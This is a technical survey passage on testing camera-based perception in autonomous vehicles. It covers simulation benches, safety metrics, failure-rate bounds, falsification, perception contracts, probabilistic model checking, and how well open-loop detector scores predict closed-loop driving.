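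Every run starts from the same position and speed. The program seeds the random numbers with the run number, so run 17, for example, gets the same sequence of draws under all three conditions. Any difference in outcome between conditions therefore comes from the detector's probabilities. Adding a fourth condition, the defended detector with a clean sign, would show whether the defence causes trouble when there is no attack. Wu and colleagues included this condition in their tests.

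The bench treats frames as independent, but real frames are correlated. Suppose a detector reads the sign in half of 25 frames, and the car needs four readings in a row to confirm it. If the frames are independent, the car fails to confirm the sign in 43% of approaches. If readings and gaps instead come in blocks that average ten frames, it fails in about 15%, since most blocks of readings are long enough. A test with independent frames can therefore make a confirmation rule look worse than it is. It makes a tracker that drops an object after several misses look better than it is, because real gaps last longer than independent ones. Replacing the independent draws with a Markov chain corrects both errors if the tester measures the length of the gaps as well as the share of frames they take up.

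In this scene the car keeps its speed until it reaches the sign, so its behavior doesn't affect the readings of that sign. The feedback begins at the next sign. A car that missed the first sign, a 50 km/h limit, arrives at 70 km/h and gets about 26 frames between 30 and 5 m from the next one, whereas a car that slowed down gets 36. Missing one sign therefore makes the car more likely to miss the next. The feedback is stronger at a stop sign, because the car brakes while the sign is still in view.

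### Measuring the outcome

In the formulas below, v is the car's speed, L the limit at its current position and a its acceleration.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | runs with a violation / all runs |
| Collision rate | runs with a collision / all runs |
| Peak overspeed | largest value of max(0, v − L) |
| Time-integrated overspeed | ∫ max(0, v − L) dt |
| Needless deceleration | largest value of −a where a car with correct readings would not brake |
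| Distance left at the stop line | position of the line − position where the car's front stops |
| Minimum time to collision | smallest value of gap / (v − speed of the car ahead), while v is the higher speed |

The definition of a violation needs a tolerance because every car in the bench passes the sign at 70 km/h and briefly exceeds the new limit, even if it reads the sign perfectly. The tester could count a violation only if the car is still going faster than 55 km/h when it is 100 m past the sign.

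For the same reason, peak overspeed is useless in this scene, since it is 20 km/h in every run. Time-integrated overspeed, which is how much farther the car has travelled than it would have at the limit, separates the runs well. Over the 300 m after the sign, it is about 9 m for a car that slows down and 86 m for one that does not. Peak overspeed becomes informative when the car is already doing 50 km/h and may misread a 50 sign as an 80, because a car that reads the sign correctly then never exceeds the limit.

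The distance left at a stop line is positive if the car stops before the line and negative if it stops beyond it. Wu and colleagues sorted their runs into safe stops before the line, marginal stops on or slightly beyond it, and missed stops, in which the car never confirmed the sign. They recorded the distance only for safe and marginal stops because a car that never brakes for the sign has no stopping position. The average distance can therefore look safe even if many cars drove through, so readers also need the share of missed stops.

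Time to collision can also make a dangerous gap look safe. If a car follows 1 m behind another at the same speed, its time to collision is infinite, because the gap won't close unless one of them changes speed. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by subtracting the car's stopping distance from the free distance ahead of it, and counting the car as safe only while the result is positive. A car doing 50 km/h that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 28 m to stop, so with 30 m of free road it has 2 m to spare.

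Continuous measures often reveal an effect that collision counts cannot. In the junction tests, Nascimento and colleagues could not tell whether a shift in the other cars' positions made collisions more likely. They estimated a 46% increase in the odds, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 32% decrease to a 174% increase. The same error clearly reduced the average minimum distance to the nearest car, by 1.52 m. Closer passes do not always mean more collisions, though. Errors about the third car reduced the minimum distance by 1.43 m but also made collisions rarer.

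### How much a few runs can show

If a car fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
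| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

Ten runs without a failure are thus compatible with a car that fails one time in four. The defended detector in the bench, which fails in 11% of runs, would complete ten runs without a failure about a third of the time, and three runs 72% of the time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues made 25 runs for each combination of task, town and weather. Piazzoni and colleagues made at least 30 runs per experiment in 2020 and 500 in 2023.

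The runs also have to differ from each other. If neither the simulator nor the driving software contains any randomness, ten runs from the same starting point will be identical. Testers can vary the starting position, the light or the random draws.

Even a very low upper bound on the hazard rate applies only to conditions like those tested. Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu over several weeks without causing a dangerous situation, which puts the upper bound at 0.06% of such faults. They then used a statistical model of the software to search for critical faults. In less than four hours, the search identified 561 candidates, 460 of which created a hazard when injected. They were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

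Most random faults did no harm because the software recalculated its result within a fraction of a second, its filters smoothed out brief errors, and the car usually had room to spare. In one simulated motorway scene, a car cutting in reduced the spare distance from 20 m to 2 m, and a fault that raised the throttle at that moment caused a crash. Random testing rarely produces a fault at such a moment. An attacker chooses the sign and the place, so a low failure rate under random faults is weak evidence of safety under attack.

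### From simulation to road

More runs make the estimate for the simulated car more precise, but they cannot show whether a real car would behave the same way. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16 scale model car on a physical track with a digital copy of it on a simulated track, using the same three types of neural network to keep to the lane. The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed, so matching network outputs do not guarantee matching behaviour. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, because the model car could not record its own position and the researchers had to estimate it from the camera images.

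Stocco and colleagues also corrupted or attacked the images in 642 runs. Corrupted images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in the simulator, while attacks caused fewer. If the same holds for sign readers, simulator tests underestimate the danger of bad conditions and overestimate the danger of attacks. Whether it does is uncertain, because the experiment used a small, slow car with no traffic around it and tested steering instead of speed. Simulation could still have halved the number of physical tests if they had been chosen according to how uncertain the networks were in the simulator.

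A tester can use a perception error model instead of rendered images. Piazzoni and colleagues cite the argument that realistic images are unnecessary as long as the planner receives errors with the same distribution as on the road. This is reasonable for a sign that the tester has filmed at every relevant distance, but harder to defend for rain, glare or a dirty lens if the tester has no footage of them.

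By 2026, researchers were also making the images more realistic by building simulators from recorded drives. Many of these simulators use Gaussian splatting, which represents a filmed scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs in three dimensions. A computer can then render the scene from positions where the camera never was.

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, tested how much this changes a car's behaviour. They drove a research car along 450 m of a residential street in Munich. A neural network steered by camera, and a PID controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street in CARLA with its bends and parked cars, and ran the same network once with CARLA's own images and once with images from Gaussian splatting:

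| | Real street | CARLA images | Gaussian splatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route covered | 100% | 20 to 23% | 100% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | not reported | 67.3% |

Anyone who had relied on CARLA's images would have rejected a system that could drive down the real street. The evidence is thin because there were only three runs in each setting. If the images made no difference, three failures and three successes would still split this way by chance one time in 20. The improved simulation also differed from reality. Its car spent two thirds of the route outside the driving corridor, by about half a metre on average, and steered more smoothly than the real one. The speed was fixed, so the experiment gives no information about braking. Jannussi and colleagues had not yet added moving traffic or roadside objects to the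 reconstruction, and a test of speed signs would need both.

A recording shows each object only from the side that the camera passed. This is a minor problem for a sign, because a car that brakes for it stays on roughly the same line, so its camera captures the same views at different times. Other cars are harder to reproduce because the simulated car may meet them at angles that the camera never recorded. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, generate a complete three-dimensional vehicle from a single recorded view and place it in the rebuilt scene. They fine-tuned their generator on 600,000 images of about 20,000 real vehicles, which brought its output closer to real images, and then had a camera-based planner drive among the generated cars.

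Some simulators built from video do not test a detector. *Dash2Sim* (2026) converts ordinary dashcam footage of road works into scenes for closed-loop driving, with cones, arrow boards and temporary signs. The planner receives these objects as data instead of detecting them in images. The scenes can show whether a planner copes with the layout of real road works, but a tester must add perception errors to find out what happens when the camera misses a temporary speed limit.

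## Searching for failures and proving their absence, from 2017

Random test runs rarely include the worst case, as Jha and colleagues found with their random faults. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a neural network that learned to control a car in a motorway simulator. The cars ahead almost never braked hard, so the network did not learn to allow for it. When the researchers had the car in front make an emergency stop, they collected 3,593 trajectories that ended in a crash. The network did not use a camera, which would have added errors of its own. Since 2017, researchers have deliberately searched for such cases or tried to prove that a system has none.

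### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A search needs a score that shows whether it is getting closer to a failure. The number of crashes is a poor guide, because it stays at zero until the first crash. Researchers therefore write the safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The rule that a car must never hit the obstacle ahead becomes

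G (dist(t) > 0)

where G means "at all times" and dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle. The robustness value ρ measures how far a run is from breaking the rule. For this rule it is the smallest distance during the run:

ρ = min dist(t)

A car that stops 3 m short has a robustness of 3, and a negative value means the run broke the rule. If a car must never exceed the speed limit by more than 5 km/h, one that reaches 62 km/h in a 50 km/h zone scores −7. If a car must obey two rules at once, the lower value counts.

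Falsification means searching for a run with negative robustness. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) calls minimising robustness the most prominent approach. Robustness is hard to minimise because the minimum over time can jump from one moment of the run to another, and because the simulator is complicated. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), this is why researchers mostly use trial-and-error methods that do not need the slope of the robustness function.

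### Compositional falsification

A camera makes the search far larger. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) simulated a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) approaching a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. Radar measured distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the braking system relied on a neural network that classified camera images, and went into a warning mode if the network reported a car. Each image had 1000 × 600 pixels with three colour channels, so there were 256^1,800,000 possible images.

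Dreossi and colleagues began by leaving the pictures out. They replaced the network with an imaginary one that was always right, and computed the combinations of initial speed and distance from which the car avoided a crash. Then they repeated this with a network that was always wrong. If the car crashes even with perfect perception, the fault lies in the controller or the brakes, and if it stops even when the network is always wrong, perception errors do no harm. Perception decides the outcome only in the remaining cases, which Dreossi and colleagues called the region of uncertainty:

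region of uncertainty = safe with the perfect network, but unsafe with the always-wrong one

Next they searched this region for pictures that the real network got wrong. They took a picture of a desert road and varied the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, rather than individual pixels, because most combinations of pixels look like noise. They tested 1,000 combinations of these three values, spaced to cover the range more evenly than random draws would, and interpolated between the results to map where the network failed. AlexNet, one of the two networks tested, tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road.

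Finally, they ran the complete simulation with pictures that AlexNet had misclassified:

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Robustness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | no crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | no crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | no crash |

The error was harmless in half of these cases. In the 27 mph case, moving the other car from the middle of the road to the side, where AlexNet recognised it, raised the robustness from −23.86 to 9.09. The other network, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a picture of a car 4.88 m away, which could not affect braking because the radar covered that distance.

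The simulated braking system probably contributed as much to the crashes as AlexNet did. At 25 mph, even gentle braking stops a car within 18 m, so a radar with a range of 30 m should have been enough by itself. The method is still useful here because it shows that this controller depended on the camera's early warning.

In a second simulator, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to detect cows on the road. It classified 95% of the validation images correctly. The researchers varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, found clusters of pictures that the network got wrong, and used those pictures in driving simulations. In most of those runs, the car hit the cow.

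Later methods use the simulated drive to guide the search. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, predict where the car is heading, pick out near misses and try small changes to the scenario around each one. In CARLA, this was 2.49 times as fast as a random search and exposed 128.70% more failures. It also exposed 38.09% more than an earlier failure predictor. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), several software agents share the search, and the one that handles perception errors uses a large language model. The tests ran in a simple traffic simulator with no camera images, where the agents corrupted the car's information about itself and nearby traffic.

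A search that finds no failure may have missed one. Dreossi and colleagues did not expect to prove such a system correct, but they suggested that their way of dividing the problem could also help with proofs.

### Replacing the detector with a contract

Proving that a camera-guided car is safe would mean checking every image the camera could record. According to *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), the traditional tools need too much computing power for networks of realistic size. It is also unclear what to prove about the network, because nobody can define a lane or a stop sign exactly in pixels. Rules for the whole car are much easier to state, such as that it must stay in its lane or stop before the line.

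A perception contract replaces the network with a bound on its error in each state of the car, so the safety proof need not involve images. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), the car is safe if the network's output always lies within the bound (conformance) and the controller keeps the car safe for every value within the bound (correctness).

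Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues derived the width of the bound from the controller in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). They simulated an electric vehicle that kept to its lane using LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into cells, for example 0.3 m wide and 3° across. For each cell they used at least 300 images to estimate LaneNet's typical output, which let them correct for any constant bias. An optimisation program then found the smallest deviation from this output that would make the controller break the rule, and they set the bound just below it. A program checker could then verify the controller's code with the bound in place of LaneNet.

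When Hsieh and colleagues tested LaneNet, more than 90% of its outputs stayed within the bounds in several of the smallest cells. Very few did near the centre of the lane, because the researchers had required that the vehicle's tracking error never grow, and an almost centred vehicle needs almost perfect perception to meet that requirement. They considered this failure unimportant, since a centred vehicle is in little danger. They also warned against reading the percentages as probabilities that the vehicle is safe, because the test images did not necessarily reflect how often each situation occurs on the road.

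### The distance error a stopping car can tolerate

The same reasoning gives a bound for a car approaching a stop line. Suppose the car travels at speed v, can brake at 6.0 m/s², and estimates its distance to the line 20 times a second. The true distance is D and the estimate is D + e, where e is the error. In each frame, a simple controller brakes fully if

D + e ≤ v²/(2·6.0) + m

and otherwise holds its speed. The first term on the right is the stopping distance and m is a safety margin.

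The car can still stop in time as long as D is at least the stopping distance. If the controller holds its speed for one more frame, which lasts Δt = 0.05 s, the car moves v·Δt closer to the line. The controller must therefore brake in any frame in which D is less than the stopping distance plus v·Δt. In the worst case D is only just below this value. Inserting it into the braking condition gives the largest overestimate that still triggers the brakes:

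e ≤ m − v·Δt

If the brakes take a time τ to respond, the car travels a further v·τ, and the bound shrinks to m − v·(Δt + τ). With a margin of 5 m:

| Speed | Tolerated error, instant brakes | With a brake delay of 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 4.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 35 mph | 4.2 m | 1.1 m |

The bound applies only near the point where the car must brake. At 30 mph, a car whose brakes act instantly doesn't need to start braking until it is 15.7 m from the line, so overestimating the distance at 40 m does no harm. At 15.7 m, an error of 4.3 m is 28% of the distance. Software that estimates distance from the width of a stop sign beside the line makes this error if it draws the box around the sign 22% too narrow.

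This controller holds the car's speed when a frame has no detection, so such a frame has the same effect as an unlimited overestimate. At 30 mph, the 5 m margin is enough for six of these frames in a row with instant brakes, but only two with the delay. A controller that remembers the line's position could tolerate more.

Underestimating the distance to the line only makes the car stop early, so the rule against crossing the line does not limit the size of this error, although a rule against needless braking would.

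### Calculating failure probabilities from a confusion matrix

A contract forbids errors beyond its bound, but many detectors occasionally make large ones. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely such errors were to cause a failure. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway by camera. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and its heading. They sorted its outputs into five positions and three headings, and compared them with the truth on 11,108 images. The resulting confusion matrix shows how often the network reports each value for each true value. For the heading it was:

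| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues then replaced the camera and the network with these percentages. At each step, the model draws a reported position and heading, the controller chooses a steering action, and the aircraft moves to a new state. Perception error models in simulation work similarly, but a simulation samples only some of the possible runs, while a program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all of them. The model checker calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35° from the centre line, within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the model depends on the number of output categories,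 not the size of the network.

The percentages are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but this took so long that they could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

They also tested a run-time guard, which checks values inside the network for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Headings were correct for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell. If each new image passes or fails independently, a limit of ten failures makes the probability of aborting from any given starting image about three in 100 million, but that assumption would not hold with a dirty lens.

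### Applications to road vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied this approach to emergency braking in CARLA, using the YOLO11 detector and a stationary car as the obstacle. They pointed out that a table of detection rates can be misleading because the rates come from limited data and each is an average over a range of distances. The detector may do much worse than that average at the far end of the range.

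They therefore replaced the detection rate for each range of distances with a confidence interval. They set each interval's confidence high enough for all the intervals to be correct at once with the chosen overall confidence. With 20 ranges and an overall confidence of 95%, for example, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%. They then widened each interval by the amount the detection rate changes within the range, which they estimated from a fitted curve. The model checker used these intervals to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of avoiding a collision.

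The data came from 500 approaches at 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 detection results. To check the bounds, Cleaveland and colleagues ran the complete system another 500 times, starting at 20 m/s from 50 m away. In 330 of these runs, the car came within 5 m of the obstacle, which counted as a failure. To avoid this, the car had to brake at an average of 4.4 m/s², and the controller braked only when YOLO11 detected the obstacle in the current frame. The bounds contained the measured result for every width of distance range tested, although they became loose when the ranges were wide. The bounds calculated from plain detection rates never contained it, even with 181,000 data points.

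Miao and colleagues used a contract while the car was driving. Their simulated car used a YOLO detector and LaneNet to follow another car and keep to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With YOLO and LaneNet, it hit the car ahead or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog and in none of the other nine.

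A contract gives the possible readings for a given true state, but a moving car has only the reading. Miao and colleagues therefore trained a second network that takes a reading and outputs the true states that could have produced it. The controller then acted on the most dangerous of these states. If YOLO reports 20 m to the car ahead and the true distance could be from 14 to 23 m, the controller uses 14 m. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased driving time by only 2.8% on average.

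In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes missing from the list. Miao and colleagues trained the second network on 5,000 readings from three hours of simulated driving, and on test data its list included the true state 91.2% of the time. Nine of these 12 scenarios used the same steering controller, and none used the simplest one. So the controller may affect how often the contract fails, perhaps by steering the car into states where the networks do worse.

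*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives a condition under which a vehicle with imperfect perception remains stable, and an upper limit on the error that remains once the vehicle has settled.

### When an attacker leaves the range of the data

Testers estimate contracts and confusion matrices from data, but an attacker can create images unlike any in that data. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change over time. A printed patch that hides a stop sign violates this assumption. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes a similar weakness in emergency brakes and cruise control. Their designers typically assume that detection errors are brief and unrelated to each other, but an attacker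 can make them last.

The 4.3 m tolerance at the stop line follows from the car's speed, brakes and controller, so it holds even under attack. The objection applies only to the measured claim that the detector stays within that tolerance. An attack can invalidate this claim, and footage of attacked signs can test it only for the attacks filmed.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) calculate how the image changes as the camera moves and derive bounds on the system's behaviour from that, instead of estimating errors from data. They tested this on standard control problems, not road vehicles. The bounds would not cover a patch, because a patch is not a change in geometry.

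Another response is to monitor the detector during the drive, as the TaxiNet guard does. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses human-readable rules to flag conditions in which perception is untrustworthy. Neither monitor can check the contract directly, because the vehicle has no access to the true state. Both rely on indirect signs of error, and an attacker who knows these signs can try to design a patch that avoids producing them.

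Researchers have also looked for statistical guarantees that still hold when conditions change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) models each environment condition separately and bounds the probability of an error however those conditions alternate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step after the proof to check whether the guarantee still holds in the environment where the system will operate. Both methods need data from the new conditions.

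Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a bound for the next one. If 95% of past distance errors were below 2 m, the next error has about a 95% chance of being below 2 m, provided conditions stay the same. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two versions for changing conditions, in a monitor that predicts collisions up to five time steps ahead. The robust version assumes that conditions change only by a limited amount, but an attacker could change them more. The adaptive version allows any change but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. In its usual form, it adjusts the bound after each observed error so that the bound holds in the desired share of cases over the long run. A car can therefore meet that target over a whole journey and still fail at a single altered stop sign.

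## Whether a detector's test score predicts how the car drives, from 2018

Researchers usually compare detectors by their scores on recorded images. Since 2018, several groups have tested the same driving software in both open loop and closed loop to find out whether the software with the better score also drives better.

### The case for component scores

Component scores are quick to compute because testers can label a recording once, reuse it for every later version of the detector, and process its frames on many computers at the same time. A closed-loop simulation has to run step by step, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report takes hours per model in CARLA, in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. Its results are also less repeatable, since the same model can score about 5 points out of 100 higher or lower with different random numbers. Philion, Kar and Fidler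 (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that a reliable comparison on real roads takes a very large number of miles, because no two drives are alike and failures are rare.

A component score also helps to locate a fault. If a car runs a stop sign, the cause could be the detector, the tracker, the planner or the brakes. If the detector finds the sign in only 20% of frames between 20 and 30 m, engineers know to work on the detector. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, call the separate testing of components "extremely fruitful". But end-to-end models can't be tested this way, because they turn images directly into driving commands.

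Much of the evidence on whether test scores predict how a car drives comes from such end-to-end models and from planners. It applies only partly to sign detectors, because a detector's errors pass through more software before they affect acceleration or braking.

### Steering models that scored well and crashed

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA from camera images, and tested each at several stages of training. In the open-loop test, they compared the network's steering angle with an expert program's on recorded drives. In the closed-loop test, the network steered while the expert program controlled the throttle and brakes. They counted how many of 25 trips the car completed in a town and weather that were not in the network's training data.

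They then correlated the two results. A correlation of 0 means that the steering error gives no indication of driving success, and 1 means that the two match perfectly (leaving out the minus sign, since a larger error should mean less success):

| Open-loop measure | Correlation with driving success |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with disturbances added to the recorded drives | 0.54 |
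| Squared error, front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Share of frames with a large error relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the usual measure, squared error on the front camera, accounts for only 15% of the variation in driving success. These figures cover only the better-scoring half of the results. Leaving out the other half tends to lower a correlation because the remaining networks are more alike, but a developer would choose a network from the better half anyway.

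Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error that lasts a second or two can end a trip but hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether a developer could use the scores to pick the network that drove best from a small group. Choosing by squared error found it in 6 of 12 cases, compared with about five expected from random choice, given the group sizes. Choosing by the share of frames with a large relative error found it in 10. The driving results were imprecise, since with 25 trips, the outcome of a single trip changes the success rate by four percentage points.

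In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on two publicly available steering models, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 randomly generated scenarios. A model passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

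| Number of scenarios | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed the open-loop test only | 22 | 17 |
| Passed the closed-loop test only | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

The tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the model passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test. For Autumn, this pattern could be chance. It passed the closed-loop test only four times, and if the two tests were unrelated, all four passes would still fall among the scenarios with small open-loop errors about 6% of the time. For Chauffeur, the equivalent probability is about 0.1%. The exact disagreement rates depend on the thresholds, which Ul Haq and colleagues set by common sense and experience. Their follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), again found that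 open-loop tests missed many safety violations.

### Why the two tests disagree

An average score gives every frame the same weight, but whether a car can stop for a sign depends mostly on the frames from the critical range.

Small errors can also add up and move the car to a place where the software performs worse. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase point 1° too far left, the car drifts 1.5 m sideways within 22 m unless the software corrects the error in later frames. An error that alternates between 1° left and 1° right has the same average size but barely moves the car. In one of Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios, the error stayed below 1° in every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane.

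Once the car has drifted, its camera shows the road from an angle that recordings of good driving rarely contain. Images from side cameras resemble the view from a car pointing the wrong way, which probably explains why they improved the prediction so much in Codevilla and colleagues' experiment. Adding up the steering errors over successive frames did not improve the correlation, although it should also have helped.

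Trackers, confirmation rules and controllers keep other errors from changing how the car drives. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested stop-sign attacks that fooled the detector in over 70% of frames but caused no violations.

Whether a test score overstates or understates how well a car drives depends on the system. The steering models, which had no later stage to filter their output, drove worse than their scores suggested. A detector's score may understate how well a car drives if the car also has a tracker and a sign memory, at least when the errors are brief.

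### Scoring a detector by the planner's reaction

Philion and colleagues proposed a way to keep the convenience of recorded data while giving more weight to the errors that matter. They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measure how much the plan changes. Their planner is a neural network that learned from about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It divides the surroundings into squares of 0.3 m and estimates how likely the car is to be in each square at each moment over the next four seconds or so. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

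PKL = Σ over future moments of D(P‖Q), with D(P‖Q) = Σ over squares of P·ln(P/Q)

P is the probability of a square given the true objects, and Q is its probability given the detected objects. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose that at a single moment the planner can either drive on or stop, and that it gives driving on a 90% probability when the road is clear. If the detector reports a nonexistent car directly ahead and that probability falls to 10%, the score is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the nonexistent car is in a car park instead and the plan stays the same, the score is 0. A conventional score counts one false detection in each case.

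To test this on real scenes, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from the list of true objects. PKL worsened when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the standard nuScenes score stayed about the same. They also surveyed people about 75 scenes in which the two scores gave opposite rankings of which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL ranked as more dangerous.

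The survey is weak evidence. Philion and colleagues doubted that all the participants had understood the task, because some comments described collisions when the animation showed only detection errors. The survey also measured which errors look dangerous to people, not which ones cause crashes.

A more basic limitation is that PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change causes. In the two-outcome example, missing a real car ahead raises the probability of driving on from 10% to 90% and also scores 1.76, even though it causes a collision and the phantom car causes a needless stop. The score also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Philion and colleagues' planner receives road users, barriers and parts of a map, but no traffic signs, so scoring a sign reader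 would require a different planner.

### Judging detection against stopping distance

Testers can account for the distance to a stop sign without using a planner. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ask whether detection is reliable before the car reaches its stopping distance. They put this distance at 25.55 m for a car travelling at 30 mph on a dry road, with a reaction time of about one second. They required the average confidence of five detectors to reach 0.75 before that point and stay at least that high.

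They simulated 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction in CARLA, then another 1,056 with harsher conditions and more kinds of obstruction. The detectors met the criterion in many of the first 972. Fog and low light reduced confidence the most. But even in clear weather, a parked ambulance covering part of the sign kept the average near zero at 25.55 m, and the average did not pass 0.75 until about 13.5 m. With an altered sign, also in clear weather, the average fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 at 31.55 m, rose to about 0.70 at 22.55 m, and fell again to 0.42 at 16.55 m. It did not stay high until about 8 m.

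The criterion is lenient in two respects. Its stopping distance of 25.55 m at 30 mph assumes a one-second reaction and emergency braking at about 7 m/s². With the same reaction time and gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², the car would need about 40 m. Vassilev and colleagues also used the dry-road distance in their simulations of heavy rain, although they calculate about 51 m on wet asphalt.

It may be too strict in other respects. The simulated car drove at constant speed whatever the detectors found, so the loop was open, and it had no tracker. An average of 0.4 could mean that two detectors found the sign with full confidence and three missed it, and a car using either of those two would have detected it.

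A test with a real car shows why the tracker matters. A person partly blocked the stop sign while a driver approached at 10 mph. The detector's average confidence was above 0.75 from 28 m to about 12 m, dropped to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered at 7 m, just before the stopping distance of about 6 m. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as unsafe. The worst part of the drop, from 11 to 9 m, lasted about 0.45 seconds. If a detector missed the sign for that long, a tracker like Apollo's, which allows six misses, would lose the sign, but one that allows 40 would not. In a second run at 25 mph, a tracker could not have helped, because the average confidence stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of about 19 m. It passed 0.75 only at about 13 m.

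### Correlations between driving benchmarks

By 2025, developers of end-to-end systems commonly used benchmarks that fall between the two kinds of test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the extent to which each benchmark is closed-loop. In the first version of NAVSIM, the system plans once from a recorded scene, and a simple simulation follows the plan for a few seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The survey classifies this as an open-loop test. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, is fully closed-loop.

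The second version of NAVSIM also tests whether a system can recover from a small deviation. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before the test, they use Gaussian splatting to render each scene from positions that the car might reach after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's path. The system plans from the original image and then from the rendered ones. Scores from the rendered images count more if their positions are close to where the first plan ended.

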